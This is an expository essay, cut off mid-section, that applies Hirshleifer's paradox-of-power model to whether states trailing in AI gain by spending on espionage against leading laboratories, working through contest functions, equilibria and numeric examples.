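# The Paradox of Power and the Incentive of Trailing States to Steal AI Technology

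## The choice between producing and taking

The paradox of power is a result in the economics of conflict, which studies how people, firms and states divide their resources between making wealth and fighting over it. The result concerns two rivals, one with more resources than the other. Each must divide its resources between production (making something of value) and appropriation (taking what others have made or defending its own output from them).

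Suppose the government of a state that trails in artificial intelligence has an additional hundred engineers for a year. They could help train better models in the state's own laboratories, or they could help its intelligence service steal what the leading state's laboratories have already built. The government has to decide which use of the engineers would get the state further.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that when rivals fight over income in general, the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into appropriation than the richer side does. As a result, the poorer side often closes part of the gap.

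Hirshleifer found that the poorer side in a conflict gains ground on the richer one unless the conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a lead in effort turns into a much larger lead in winnings. Most people would expect the richer side to gain, because a rich state can outspend a poor one on soldiers or spies and still have more left over for production. Hirshleifer used the result to explain, among other things, why politics can move income from the rich to the poor.

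A state can take several kinds of AI technology. Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without having paid to train it. Research methods, such as a recipe for preparing data or for training with less computing power, help a state build its own next model. AI runs on specialised processors, so chip designs are also valuable, though they are of little use to a state without a factory that can make the chips. A developer can also collect the outputs of a rival's model in bulk and train its own model on them. This method, called distillation, transfers some of the ability without access to the weights. In all these cases the owner keeps its own copy, unlike the owner of stolen grain or conquered land.

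### Where the idea comes from

The idea that people can live by taking is old in economics. In 1906 Vilfredo Pareto divided human effort into two uses, making goods and appropriating the goods that others make. Francis Edgeworth had made a similar distinction in 1881 between "war" and "contract". Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, quote both and complain that later economic models left out appropriation and war. Those models mostly assume that property is perfectly safe and costs nothing to protect.

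Skaperdas makes the same complaint in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* with a story about two castaways. Robinson has fish and Xena has coconuts. In a textbook, the problem would be to find the price at which they trade, but Xena is a warrior princess and could take the fish by force. Once Robinson realizes this, he has to spend some of his time on defence, so there is less fish to go round even if Xena never attacks.

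The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo combined production and appropriation in one model in a 1954 book. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in their survey *Economics of Conflict*, know of no earlier model that did so. Haavelmo wanted to explain why some regions of the world are so much richer than others, and according to the University of Oslo's summary of the book, his analysis also covered strategic behaviour between countries. He won a Nobel Prize for his work on statistical methods, but economists almost completely ignored this part of his work. One exception is Moene (2012), who added appropriation to a model of economic growth in *Dissimilarities in Economic Evolution* and showed how small initial differences in resources and institutions can open large gaps between similar countries. So appropriation does not narrow gaps in every model, least of all in models that run over many years.

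Research picked up in the late 1980s. Hirshleifer published an early form of the model in 1988, and Herschel Grossman, Stergios Skaperdas, and others soon developed their own versions. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) showed that two sides without secure property need not fight, and that one can dominate the other even while they cooperate.

None of this work requires violence. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* also counts lawsuits, strikes and manoeuvres for promotion as conflict, and uses war mainly as a convenient metaphor. These activities all move wealth around without adding to it, and use some of it up in the process. Espionage fits that description fairly well, except that copying leaves the original in place.

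### The parts of the model

State 1 has resources R1 and state 2 has resources R2. These resources are anything that could be used for either production or appropriation, such as money, skilled people or computing power. State 1 puts G1 into appropriation and has R1 − G1 left for production. State 2 splits R2 in the same way. G stands for "guns", but it covers everything a state uses to take the other's output and keep its own. For a state with an AI industry, G would include the officers who target foreign laboratories and the security staff who protect domestic ones.

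The basic model combines each side's attack and defence in a single variable, G, to keep the arithmetic short. Some economists have dropped this simplification. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) separate offensive weapons from fortifications and look for conditions under which nobody buys offensive weapons. In *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025) model a conflict in which one side only attacks and the other only defends, and the defender may well spend more on the conflict than the attacker.

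Everything that the two states produce goes into a common pool. If they are equally productive, the pool is:

(R1 − G1) + (R2 − G2)

State 1 receives a share p1 of the pool and state 2 receives the rest, p2. The shares depend only on G1 and G2, so a state does not get a larger share for having produced more of the pool. The model can also describe two countries with separate economies. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that p1 can stand for both the fraction of its own output that state 1 defends and the fraction of state 2's output that it seizes.

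Suppose state 1 has 100 units and puts 20 into appropriation, while state 2 has 50 units and puts in 10. The rest goes into production, so the pool is 80 + 40 = 120. If shares are proportional to appropriative effort, state 1 gets two thirds of the pool, or 80, and state 2 gets one third, or 40.

Now suppose state 2 moves one more unit from research to espionage. The pool drops to 119 because there is one less unit of research, but state 2's share rises from 33.3% to 35.5% and its income from 40 to about 42.2. With these numbers, state 2 gains from the move because it bears only part of the lost output and gets all of the increase in share.

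### From effort to share

The example assumed that shares are proportional to effort. The general formula that most of this literature uses is:

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function. It turns each side's appropriative effort into its share of the prize or its chance of winning it. Gordon Tullock introduced this one to study rent-seeking, or competition for favours such as a government licence. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, then examined its properties as a model of conflict in general.

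The exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in shares. Suppose state 1 puts in twice as much effort as state 2, with G1 = 2 and G2 = 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Calculation of p1 | State 1's share | State 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 / (1.41 + 1) | 59% | 41% |
| 1 | 2 / (2 + 1) | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 8 / (8 + 1) | 89% | 11% |

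Each state's effort is the same in every row, and state 1 spends twice as much as its rival. This gives state 1 little advantage when m = 0.5, but it takes nearly everything when m = 3.

Decisiveness matters even more to a side that is far behind in effort. If state 2 spends 20 against state 1's 100, its share is 31% at m = 0.5, 17% at m = 1, and less than 1% at m = 3. Hirshleifer also shows that when m is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort brings a smaller gain than the one before. When m is above 1, each extra unit at first brings a larger gain. For m = 3 and a rival who spends 100, this continues until effort reaches about 79, which gives a share of one third. In a contest like that, a small espionage programme would be close to a waste of money, and only a large one would pay.

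The value of m also reflects how much luck matters. Suppose each side's effort is multiplied by a random number, and the side with the larger product wins the whole prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that, for suitably chosen random numbers, the chances of winning follow exactly the formula above, and that a high m means luck matters little. As of 2006, they knew of no attempt to estimate such a function from data on real conflicts. The values 0.5, 1 and 3 are illustrations, not measurements of espionage.

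The output of the formula can be a share or a probability. Espionage involves both. A service might steadily collect research documents a few at a time, or it might make one attempt to steal a set of weights and get all or none of them. A state that cares only about its average result would value the two cases equally, but one that strongly wants to avoid ending up with nothing would prefer to collect documents steadily.

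Equal effort can also produce unequal shares, because a defender often has an advantage. The model can include this advantage by giving each side's effort a weight. If the defender's effort counts double and m = 1, an attacker has to exert twice as much effort as the defender to get half.

Hirshleifer raised a more serious objection. Under the ratio formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything, however little its rival spends. Real losers usually keep something, because the winner has to find the spoils and carry them off, which costs money even when nobody resists. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which shares depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. In one example, a side that values the prize at 400 spends about 66 on the contest. Its rival, which values the prize at only 100, does best to spend nothing and still keeps about 7%. An unguarded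 AI laboratory might be in a similar position, since a thief would still have to work out which files matter and how to use them. Most later work has still used the ratio formula, largely because the alternative often leaves a model without a simple solution.

### When neither side wants to change its budget

The extra spy benefits state 2 if state 1 keeps its own budget unchanged, but state 1 has no reason to do that. It will respond, state 2 will respond in turn, and the model needs a way to determine where this ends. Economists use the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

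The idea is easiest to see in a simpler contest that Garfinkel and Skaperdas work through before they add production. Two equal sides compete for a prize worth 100, and each pays for its own effort. Let m = 1, so that each side's expected share of the prize equals its share of total spending. If both spend 10, each expects half the prize and comes out 40 ahead. If one side raises its spending to 22 while the other stays at 10, it expects about 69 of the prize and comes out about 47 ahead. Spending 10 each is therefore not an equilibrium, because either side could gain by spending more.

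Suppose both sides spend 25. Each expects to receive 50, for a net gain of 25. If one side raised its spending to 30, its net gain would fall to about 24.5, and if it cut its spending to 20, to about 24.4. Neither side can do better by changing its budget alone, and this is the only pair of budgets for which that is true. Both sides would spend less if decisiveness were lower. At m = 0.5, each spends 12.5 in equilibrium.

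Both sides would be better off if they spent nothing and split the prize, gaining 50 each. That outcome is not an equilibrium under the ratio formula, because when one side spends nothing, the other can win the whole 100 with even a tiny effort. A binding agreement would solve the problem, but no court above two sovereign states can reliably enforce one. Self-interested choices can therefore settle at an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than they could be.

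In the full model, the two sides start with different resources and compete for the common pool, which shrinks whenever either side takes a unit out of production. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of budgets, G1 and G2, at which neither state could raise its income by moving one more unit between its laboratories and its spies.

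## Why the poorer side puts more into taking

In this example, two states are equally good at research, so an engineer produces as much in one as in the other. State 1 has resources of 200 and state 2 has resources of 100. Decisiveness is 1, so shares are proportional to effort.

Suppose both states start by putting a fifth of their resources into appropriation, which means 40 units for state 1 and 20 for state 2. The pool is 240. State 1 gets two thirds of it, or 160, and state 2 gets 80. This is not an equilibrium, because state 2 can do much better. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, derive a side's best reply to its rival's effort when m = 1. If each side's entire output is open to the other, the reply is:

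G2 = √(G1 × (R1 + R2)) − G1

With G1 at 40 and total resources of 300, this comes to about 70. By raising its effort from 20 to 70, state 2 increases its income from 80 to 121, while state 1's income falls from 160 to 70. State 1 then has reason to raise its own effort to about 75, and state 2 follows it up to 75. There the process stops. If either side went on to 85, its income would slip from 75 to 74.4, and if it cut back to 65, to 74.3. (The back-and-forth is only a way of finding the answer. In the model, both sides choose their budgets at the same time.)

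So each state spends 75, which is 37.5% of state 1's resources and 75% of state 2's. This shrinks the pool to 150, which the two states split equally. Each ends up with 75, even though state 1 started with twice as much as state 2.

### The general solution

The same answer comes out of a short calculation that works for any resources and any decisiveness. State 1's income is its share of the pool:

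I1 = p1 × (R1 + R2 − G1 − G2)

Moving one more unit from research to espionage costs state 1 only its own share, p1, of the lost unit of output. Under the ratio formula, one extra unit of effort raises p1 by about m × p1 × p2 / G1. State 1 should keep moving units until the gain from the last one equals the loss:

(m × p1 × p2 / G1) × pool = p1

Dividing both sides by p1 and rearranging gives:

G1 = m × p2 × pool

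Because p2 × pool is state 2's income, state 1's best budget for appropriation is m times state 2's income. By the same reasoning, state 2's best budget is m times state 1's income. In the example, m is 1 and each state's income is 75, so each spends 75 on appropriation.

These two conditions rule out unequal incomes. Suppose state 1 ended with the larger income. State 2 would then spend more on appropriation than state 1, because its spending is a multiple of state 1's income. But the side that spends more gets the larger share of the pool, so state 2 would have the larger income, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a larger income for state 2. The two states must therefore have equal incomes and equal spending on appropriation.

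The rest is arithmetic. Each side gets half the pool, so each spends m times half the pool, and the pool is whatever remains after both have spent. Solving for G gives the result that Garfinkel and Skaperdas report for equally productive sides:

G1 = G2 = m/(m + 1) × average resources

I1 = I2 = 1/(m + 1) × average resources

where average resources means (R1 + R2)/2. There is only one such equilibrium. It also requires that the poorer side can afford the effort, a condition that fails when the gap in resources is too wide.

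Decisiveness does not affect who gets what in this solution, but both sides spend more as it rises, which leaves less to share. With resources of 200 and 100, the outcomes are:

| Decisiveness (m) | Effort of each side | Part of state 1's resources | Part of state 2's resources | Income of each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 25% | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 37.5% | 75% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 50% | 100% | 50 |

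In every row, state 2 puts twice as large a share of its resources into appropriation as state 1 does. At m = 2, it does no research of its own and relies on what it can take from state 1.

The solution depends only on the two sides' total resources, not on how those resources are divided between them. If state 1 handed 50 units to state 2 before the contest, so that both had 150, each would still spend 75 and end up with 75. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also find in their model that moving resources from one side to the other does not change how much either spends on arms, as long as both have enough for the equilibrium effort.

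This also means that neither state gains much from its own growth. Suppose state 1 builds up its AI industry from 200 units to 220, with m = 1. The average rises from 150 to 160, so both states raise their effort from 75 to 80, and both incomes also rise from 75 to 80. Of the 20 units state 1 added, 5 end up as income for state 1, 5 as income for its rival, whose own resources did not grow, and 10 go into the contest.

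### Why the two efforts are equal

Each state gives up one unit of output for the last unit it moves from research into taking, whether its budget is 200 or 100. The gain from that unit depends on the two states' efforts and the size of the pool, neither of which depends on which state started out richer. Both states therefore move the same number of units. That number is a larger share of the poorer state's budget, and this is all it means to say that the poorer side "fights harder".

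Many people would expect the two sides to devote the same percentage of their resources to the contest. To see why this cannot last, let both spend half, with m = 1. State 1 spends 100, state 2 spends 50, the pool is 150, and their incomes are 100 and 50. Nothing has changed in relative terms, since state 1 is still twice as rich. But each state now has a reason to change its budget:

| Effect of one more unit of effort | State 1 | State 2 |
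|---|---|---|
| Rise in its share of the pool | 0.22 percentage points | 0.44 percentage points |
| What the larger share is worth | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Its part of the lost output | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Change in its income | −0.33 | +0.33 |

An extra unit of espionage helps state 2 more than state 1, because it adds to an effort of 50 rather than 100. State 2 also loses less from it, because it owns only a third of the pool and so bears only a third of the damage. State 1 would therefore gain by moving people from espionage back to research, and state 2 would gain by doing the reverse.

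Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, put the general principle in terms of marginal returns, meaning what the last unit brings in. A rational and self-interested side will divide its resources so that the last unit brings in as much from appropriation as it would from production. When both sides spend half their resources, appropriation still pays better than production for the poorer side and worse for the richer one. (In the experiments that the same paper reports, most people's choices came closer to the Nash equilibrium than to a cooperative outcome.)

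State 1 could put more effort into taking than state 2 can match, since it has 200 units and state 2 has only 100, but it would end up poorer. Suppose state 1 doubles its effort from 75 to 150 while state 2 stays at 75. State 1's share of the pool rises from half to two thirds, but the pool shrinks from 150 to 75 because state 1, its main producer, has taken most of its people out of production. State 1 then gets 50, down from 75.

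This answer assumes that each state in the model wants as much income as possible and does not care how much the other has. That assumption is somewhat doubtful when the two sides are great powers, because a leading state in AI may care more about staying ahead. At 150 against 75, state 1's income is 50 and state 2's is 25. State 1 has given up a third of its income to gain a lead of 25, and some governments might accept that trade.

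If both states cared only about the gap between them, then in the equilibrium at m = 1 State 2 would put all 100 of its units into appropriation, because while it is behind, anything that shrinks the pool also shrinks the gap. State 1 would put in about 145. Their incomes would be about 33 and 22, much less than the 75 each gets when it cares only about its own income. The poorer side would still catch up in part, but State 1 would stay ahead by a ratio of 1.4 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 originally.

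Durham and colleagues mention Vietnam as a notable case of a small nation that defeated a larger one. The case fits the logic insofar as the United States chose to commit far less of its resources than it could have. But it fits only loosely, because the model assumes that both sides fight over the same pool and value it equally, whereas the Vietnamese communists were fighting over their own country and the Americans were not. A side that values the prize more will spend more on it whether it is rich or poor.

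### Catching up while getting poorer

Hirshleifer distinguished between a strong and a weak form of the paradox, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain. In the strong form, the two sides start with unequal resources, but conflict leaves them with equal incomes. In the weak form, their incomes are still unequal, but less so than their starting resources. The case of 200 against 100 is an example of the strong form, since both sides end up with 75.

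The strong form of the paradox depends on the two sides being equally productive and on their outputs adding together, and it may fail when either condition changes. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models groups that fight each other while their members also fight among themselves, and finds that the paradox holds within the groups but not between them.

Both forms concern relative position, so neither implies that the poorer side ends up better off from the conflict. If property had been perfectly secure, state 2 would have put all 100 of its units into research and kept everything it made. In the equilibrium at m = 1 it has 75, which is equal to state 1's income but a quarter less than it would have had with secure property. State 1 has lost much more, falling from 200 to 75.

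State 2's choice was not a mistake. It could not stop state 1 from spending on appropriation, so secure property was never an option. Given that state 1 spends 75, state 2 does best by spending 75 as well. If it spent only 50, it would get 40% of a pool of 175, which is 70 instead of 75.

The poorer side sometimes does gain in absolute terms. With both sides able to afford the equilibrium effort, state 2's income is (R1 + R2) / (2(m + 1)). This is more than the R2 it would have under secure property if:

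R1 > (1 + 2m) × R2

State 1 must be more than three times as rich as state 2 when m = 1, but twice as rich is enough when m = 0.5. A less decisive contest helps the poorer side because both states spend less on it, and more of what state 1 produces remains for state 2 to share.

Suppose state 1 has resources of 400, state 2 has 100, and m = 0.5. Each side spends a third of the average of 250, or about 83, on the contest. That is 21% of state 1's resources and 83% of state 2's. The remaining 333 units form the pool, and each side ends up with about 167. Compared with secure property, state 2 gains 67 units and state 1 loses 233. State 1's loss is three and a half times state 2's gain because the two sides together spend 167 units on the contest.

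The difference between relative and absolute gains affects whether a trailing state would want an agreement against theft. With resources of 200 and 100 and m = 1, both states would be better off if they could make all property secure. State 1 would gain 125 and state 2 would gain 25, so neither would need compensation to agree. With resources of 400 and 100 and m = 0.5, state 2 would refuse the same agreement because it would lose 67 units. State 1 could still win its consent by offering a transfer worth between 67 and 233 units, which would leave both states better off than the contest does. The transfer might be money, or perhaps access to the technology that state 2 would otherwise try to steal. The agreement would be hard to enforce, however, because state 2 could accept the transfer and keep its spies.

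### When the poorer side runs out of resources

The equilibrium effort depends on average resources, and the average can be more than the poorer side can afford. Setting m/(m + 1) × (R1 + R2)/2 equal to R2 and rearranging shows where this happens. State 2 can match its rival only while:

R1/R2 ≤ (m + 2)/m

For m = 1 the limit is 3, which agrees with Garfinkel and Syropoulos's finding that a side with no secure output hits the limit once it holds less than a quarter of the two sides' total resources.

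Beyond the limit, the strong form fails. Suppose state 1 has 500 units and state 2 has 100, again with m = 1. Without the limit, each side would spend 150, but state 2 has only 100, so it spends all of it and produces nothing. State 1's best reply, from the formula at the start of this section, is about 145, or 29% of its resources, which leaves a pool of 355. State 1 gets 59% of the pool, or 210, and state 2 gets 41%, or 145.

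State 1 now finishes ahead because it can commit more resources than state 2, which has nothing left to add. The weak form of the paradox still holds by a wide margin, since state 1 began with five times as much as state 2 and ends with only 1.4 times as much. State 2 is better off with 145 than with the 100 it would have under secure property, even though it has given up research entirely.

No real state puts its whole AI budget into espionage. The model produces such extreme numbers because it leaves everything a state makes open to theft by its rival, including the output of the state's own laboratories. A state that can keep part of its output safe has more reason to produce.

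The limit also affects when the poorer side can gain in absolute terms. The condition R1 > (1 + 2m) × R2 applies only while state 2 can match its rival's effort, and the two requirements are compatible only when m is below 1. At higher values, state 2 runs out of resources before it reaches the point of absolute gain. The new condition is not hard to find. State 1's best budget is still m times state 2's income, so if state 2 is just breaking even, with an income of R2, then state 1 must be spending m × R2. State 2 is spending R2, so its share of the pool is 1/(1 + m^m), and the pool is R1 − m × R2. State 2 breaks even when that share of that pool equals R2, and it gains when:

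R1 > (1 + m + m^m) × R2

The two limits move in opposite directions as the contest becomes more decisive:

| Decisiveness (m) | State 2 runs out of resources if state 1 is richer by a factor of more than | State 2 gains in absolute terms if state 1 is richer by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 31 |

At a decisiveness of m = 3, a trailing state would end up richer than under secure property only if its rival were more than 31 times as rich. Nearly any two rivals that people would describe as being in a race are closer in wealth than that, so a contest this decisive would leave both poorer than secure property would.

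### When the richer side pulls ahead

Hirshleifer's 1991 paper allows for a reversal when conflict is decisive enough, and the case where state 1 has 500 units and state 2 has 100 shows how this happens. In every row of this table, state 2 spends all 100 of its units and state 1 chooses its best reply. The last column gives the richer side's final income as a multiple of the poorer side's. A number below 5 means state 2 has narrowed the gap.

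| Decisiveness (m) | State 1's effort | State 1's income | State 2's income | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 145 | 210 | 145 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 170 | 245 | 85 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 169 | 274 | 56 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 164 | 295 | 41 | 7.2 |

State 1 starts to gain relative to State 2 when m reaches about 3.1, because the same advantage in effort, roughly 1.7 to 1, wins a larger share of the pool as m rises. State 1's own effort hardly changes between m = 2 and m = 4, and even falls a little. State 2 would respond by putting in more, but it has already committed everything it has.

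At m = 2, state 2 narrows the gap from a ratio of 5 to 2.9 but ends up with less than the 100 it would have had under secure property. At m = 4, state 1 widens the gap, which a government looking only at the ratio would call a success, but state 1 ends up 205 units poorer than it would have been under secure property.

How decisive a contest has to be before the richer side gains depends on how unequal the two sides are. The reversal requires an m of about 4.3 when resources are split 2 to 1, and about 3.7 when they are split 100 to 1. When the sides are nearly equal, the poorer one can match its rival's effort until m is quite high. When they are extremely unequal, the starting gap is so wide that even a lopsided division of the pool may not exceed it. The threshold is lowest in between, at 8 to 1, where the reversal begins at exactly m = 3.

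In the 8 to 1 case, the states have resources of 800 and 100, and m = 3. State 1 spends 200 on taking, and state 2 spends all of its 100. Because state 1 makes twice the effort, its share is 2³ = 8 times as large. The remaining 600 is the pool, of which state 1 gets 533 and state 2 gets 67, so the ratio is still 8 to 1. State 1's effort is also three times state 2's income, as the condition for its best budget requires.

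To see that no other ratio does better for the richer side at m = 3, let x be the cube root of R1/R2. For the final income ratio to equal the starting ratio, state 1's effort must be x times state 2's. Putting this into the condition for state 1's best budget gives:

x³ − 3x² + 4 = 0

The left-hand side factors into (x − 2)² × (x + 1), and a positive value means that the poorer side has narrowed the gap. For positive x, the expression is zero at x = 2, where resources are 8 to 1, and positive everywhere else. So when m = 3, the poorer side narrows the gap at every degree of inequality except 8 to 1. When m is below 3, it narrows the gap at 8 to 1 as well. This threshold applies to the simple version of the model, in which the two sides are equally productive and neither can protect any of its output.

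The threshold would be much lower if the two sides could not choose their budgets. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the same ratio formula for a fight in which both sides stake everything they have and the winner takes everything. In that fight, the richer side can expect to gain if the exponent m is above 1, and the poorer side if it is below 1. If rivals with 500 and 100 units fought this way at m = 2, the richer one could expect 577 of the 600 units and the poorer one 23, a ratio of 25 to 1. In Hirshleifer's kind of contest, the ratio at m = 2 is 2.9 to 1.

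The comparison shows how much of the paradox comes from the budget decision. If a rich state had to put all its resources into the fight, it would have a large advantage in effort, and even a moderately decisive contest would favour it. When it can choose, it keeps most of its resources in production, the source of most of its income, and so gives up most of that advantage. With 500 units against a rival's 100, it puts 170 into the contest at m = 2.

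When m is above 3, a side that puts in 26% more effort than its rival gets at least twice as large a share. It is hard to say whether m is that high for the theft of AI technology. An attempt to steal model weights could succeed or fail because of one careless administrator or disgruntled employee. That much luck would suggest that m is fairly low and that the trailing state gains ground, but this is only a guess.

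## How productivity, protection and joint production change the result

In the model so far, engineers are equally productive in both states, neither state can protect any of its output, and the two outputs add up. Two states competing in AI are unlikely to meet all three conditions. Dropping them changes how much each state takes, and sometimes which one ends up ahead.

### When one side is worse at producing

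Let β1 and β2 stand for what one unit of resources produces in each state. When state 1 moves a unit from research to espionage, the pool now shrinks by β1 instead of by 1. The rest of the calculation is the same as before, and it gives:

β1 × G1 = m × I2

β2 × G2 = m × I1

Each state stops when its effort, valued at what those people would have produced in research, equals m times the other side's income. The two incomes stand in the same ratio as G1^m and G2^m, so dividing one condition by the other gives the formula that Garfinkel and Skaperdas report:

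G2/G1 = (β1/β2)^(1/(m+1))

Resources do not appear in it at all, as long as both sides can afford the effort.

Suppose both states have 120 units and m = 1, but a unit of resources produces 1 in state 1 and only a quarter in state 2. State 2 puts in twice as much effort as state 1, because the ratio of their efforts is the square root of the fourfold productivity gap. It spends 100 and state 1 spends 50. State 1's remaining 70 units add 70 to the pool and state 2's remaining 20 add 5, for a total of 75. State 2 can expect two thirds of that, or 50, and state 1 can expect 25. With secure property, state 2 would have had 30 and state 1 would have had 120.

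So the contest reverses the gap here. State 2 takes more because it gives up less by putting effort into taking, even though its spies are no more effective per unit of effort than state 1's.

| Decisiveness (m) | State 1's effort | State 2's effort | State 2's share | State 1's income | State 2's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 77 | 61% | 39 | 61 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 67% | 25 | 50 |
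| 3 | 83 | 118 | 74% | 10 | 28 |

As the contest becomes more decisive, the two states' efforts move closer together, but the state that makes more effort wins a larger share despite its smaller lead. At m = 3, state 2 has nearly three times state 1's income but is still slightly poorer than it would have been if property were secure.

Skaperdas and Vaidya get the same reversal from a model of exchange. One person can produce fish and the other corn, and both like to eat them together. If property is secure and the two start with equal endowments, the person whose good adds more to a meal earns more. If property is insecure, the winner of a contest takes everything, and that same person can expect less because each hour they spend on weapons means giving up more food. Skaperdas and Vaidya point to knights and lords, who lived better than the peasants who produced the goods, but they call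 the pattern a tendency with exceptions.

Lower productivity and a smaller budget both push a state towards taking. A poorer state that is equally productive only matches its rival's effort at taking, while a less productive state exceeds it, even with an equal budget.

The two effects can also work against each other. Suppose state 1 has 200 units and state 2 has 100, but each unit produces four times as much in state 2. At m = 1, state 1 devotes 100 units to taking and state 2 devotes 50, half of what each has. State 1 ends up with 200, the same as it would have made with secure property, while state 2 ends up with 100 instead of 400.

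State 2 had the smaller budget in this example, but its budget could produce more, so whether it was the poorer side depends on how resources are measured. Skaperdas found in 1992 that, other things being equal, a side's power falls as the productive value of its resources rises. In AI, the size of a side's resources and their productive value can easily diverge. For example, export controls on chips can reduce what each engineer can produce without changing the number of engineers.

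A trailing state gains little from getting better at research. In the example with 120 units each, if state 2 catches up completely, its productivity rises fourfold and it moves 40 units out of taking. Each state then spends 60 units on taking and has an income of 60. State 2's income rises by only 10, while state 1's rises by 35 because state 2 contributes more to the pool and takes a smaller share of it.

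Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a stronger result from Gonzalez (2005), in which a side may turn down a better technology, even a free one, to avoid the disadvantage of being productive. They mention the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD but which did not come into general use until the eleventh. Many other things could have caused so long a delay. In the simple model at m = 1, by contrast, a free improvement never makes the side that adopts it worse off.

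### When part of the output is safe

No state leaves everything it makes open to theft. Let σ be the protected share, the fraction of each side's output that the other cannot take. Each state keeps σ of what it produces, and the rest goes into the pool. With equal productivity, state 1's income is:

I1 = σ × (R1 − G1) + p1 × (1 − σ) × (R1 + R2 − G1 − G2)

Protection weakens the incentive to take in two ways. Only the unprotected share of output, 1 − σ, can be taken, and a state bears more of the loss when it shifts effort away from its own research. Suppose the pool is split equally. With nothing protected, a state loses half of each unit it stops producing. With 80% protected, it loses 0.9 of each unit, which is all of the protected 0.8 plus half of the remaining 0.2.

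The two sides still put in equal effort. If state 1 put in more, an extra unit would raise its share by less than it would raise state 2's, and would also cost it more, so both sides could not be content with their budgets. Setting the gain from the last unit equal to its cost, with G1 = G2 = G, gives:

m × (1 − σ) × (R̄ − G) / (2G) = (1 + σ)/2

where R̄ is average resources. Solving for G:

G = m × (1 − σ) × R̄ / [(1 + σ) + m × (1 − σ)]

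When σ = 0, the formula reduces to the earlier result, m/(m + 1) × R̄. When m = 1, the denominator is 2 for any σ, so effort falls linearly from half of average resources to zero as σ rises.

With resources of 200 and 100 again, m = 1 and σ = 0.8, each side spends 15. State 1 produces 185 and keeps 148 of it safe, while state 2 produces 85 and keeps 68 safe. They split the remaining pool of 54 equally, so their incomes are 175 and 95.

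| Protected share (σ) | Effort of each side | State 1's income | State 2's income | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 106 | 81 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 137.5 | 87.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 175 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |

State 2 still puts twice as large a share of its resources into taking as state 1 does (15% against 7.5% at σ = 0.8). But the difference between their incomes is always σ times the difference in their resources, so here the gap only narrows from 100 to 80. A trailing state can therefore spend heavily on espionage relative to its size and barely catch up.

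The poorer side also reaches its budget limit only at a much larger wealth gap. At m = 1 and σ = 0.8, it can match a rival up to 19 times as rich, compared with 3 times when nothing is protected.

Both states gain from protection in the table. But in the earlier case of 400 against 100 with m = 0.5, a protected share of 0.8 would raise state 1's income from 167 to 357 and cut state 2's from 167 to 117.

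It matters even more whose output is safe. The formula gives both states the same protected share, but one may guard its laboratories much better than the other. These are the outcomes for resources of 200 and 100 at m = 1, where a protected state keeps 80% of its output safe and an unprotected one keeps nothing safe:

| Protected states | State 1's effort | State 2's effort | State 1's income | State 2's income |
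|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 175 | 95 |
| Only state 1 | 26 | 39 | 178 | 57 |
| Only state 2 | 61 | 41 | 90 | 108 |

If the poorer state has good security and the richer one does not, the poorer state ends up with more income than its rival, and more than it would have had with secure property. If only the richer state has good security, even the weak form of the paradox fails, and the ratio of incomes rises from 2 to about 3.1. The poorer state's own output then makes up nearly two thirds of the pool, so it fights mostly to keep what it produced. The wider income gap assumes that the leading state wants what the trailing state produces. A leader in AI might find little worth stealing in a weaker rival's laboratories, in which case the trailing state would lose less.

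The model also assumes that each state gets its protected share for free. Real security costs money and can slow researchers down, and state 1 would have less than 175 left after paying for it.

Custom, like formal protection, can reduce spending on arms. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, total income is fixed, part of it is safe, and two sides arm to contest the rest. The contested income is divided partly according to arms and partly, by custom, into equal halves. If total income is 300, 80% of it is safe and custom plays no role, each side spends 15 on arms. If arms determine only half of the division, each spends 7.5.

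Such a custom can last only if neither side would gain by breaking it. In their model, a rule under which arms have no effect on the division can hold if open conflict would destroy at least half of the contested income. If conflict would destroy only a tenth, arms have to decide at least 40% of the division, or one side will prefer to fight. Copying a file destroys almost nothing, so if the same reasoning applies to espionage, an informal understanding between states not to steal AI technology would be hard to sustain.

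### When each side's work makes the other's more valuable

Adding up the two outputs makes sense if the states work separately. It makes less sense if they depend on each other, as two AI industries would if one supplied parts or trained researchers for the other. Hirshleifer's 1991 model allows for this. With E1 and E2 for the resources that the two sides leave in production, total income in Hirshleifer's version is:

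I = A × (E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

A is the general level of technology, and s is Hirshleifer's complementarity index, which measures how much each side's input raises the value of the other's. At s = 1 the inputs simply add up. Hirshleifer suggested that s rises as trade links nations more closely.

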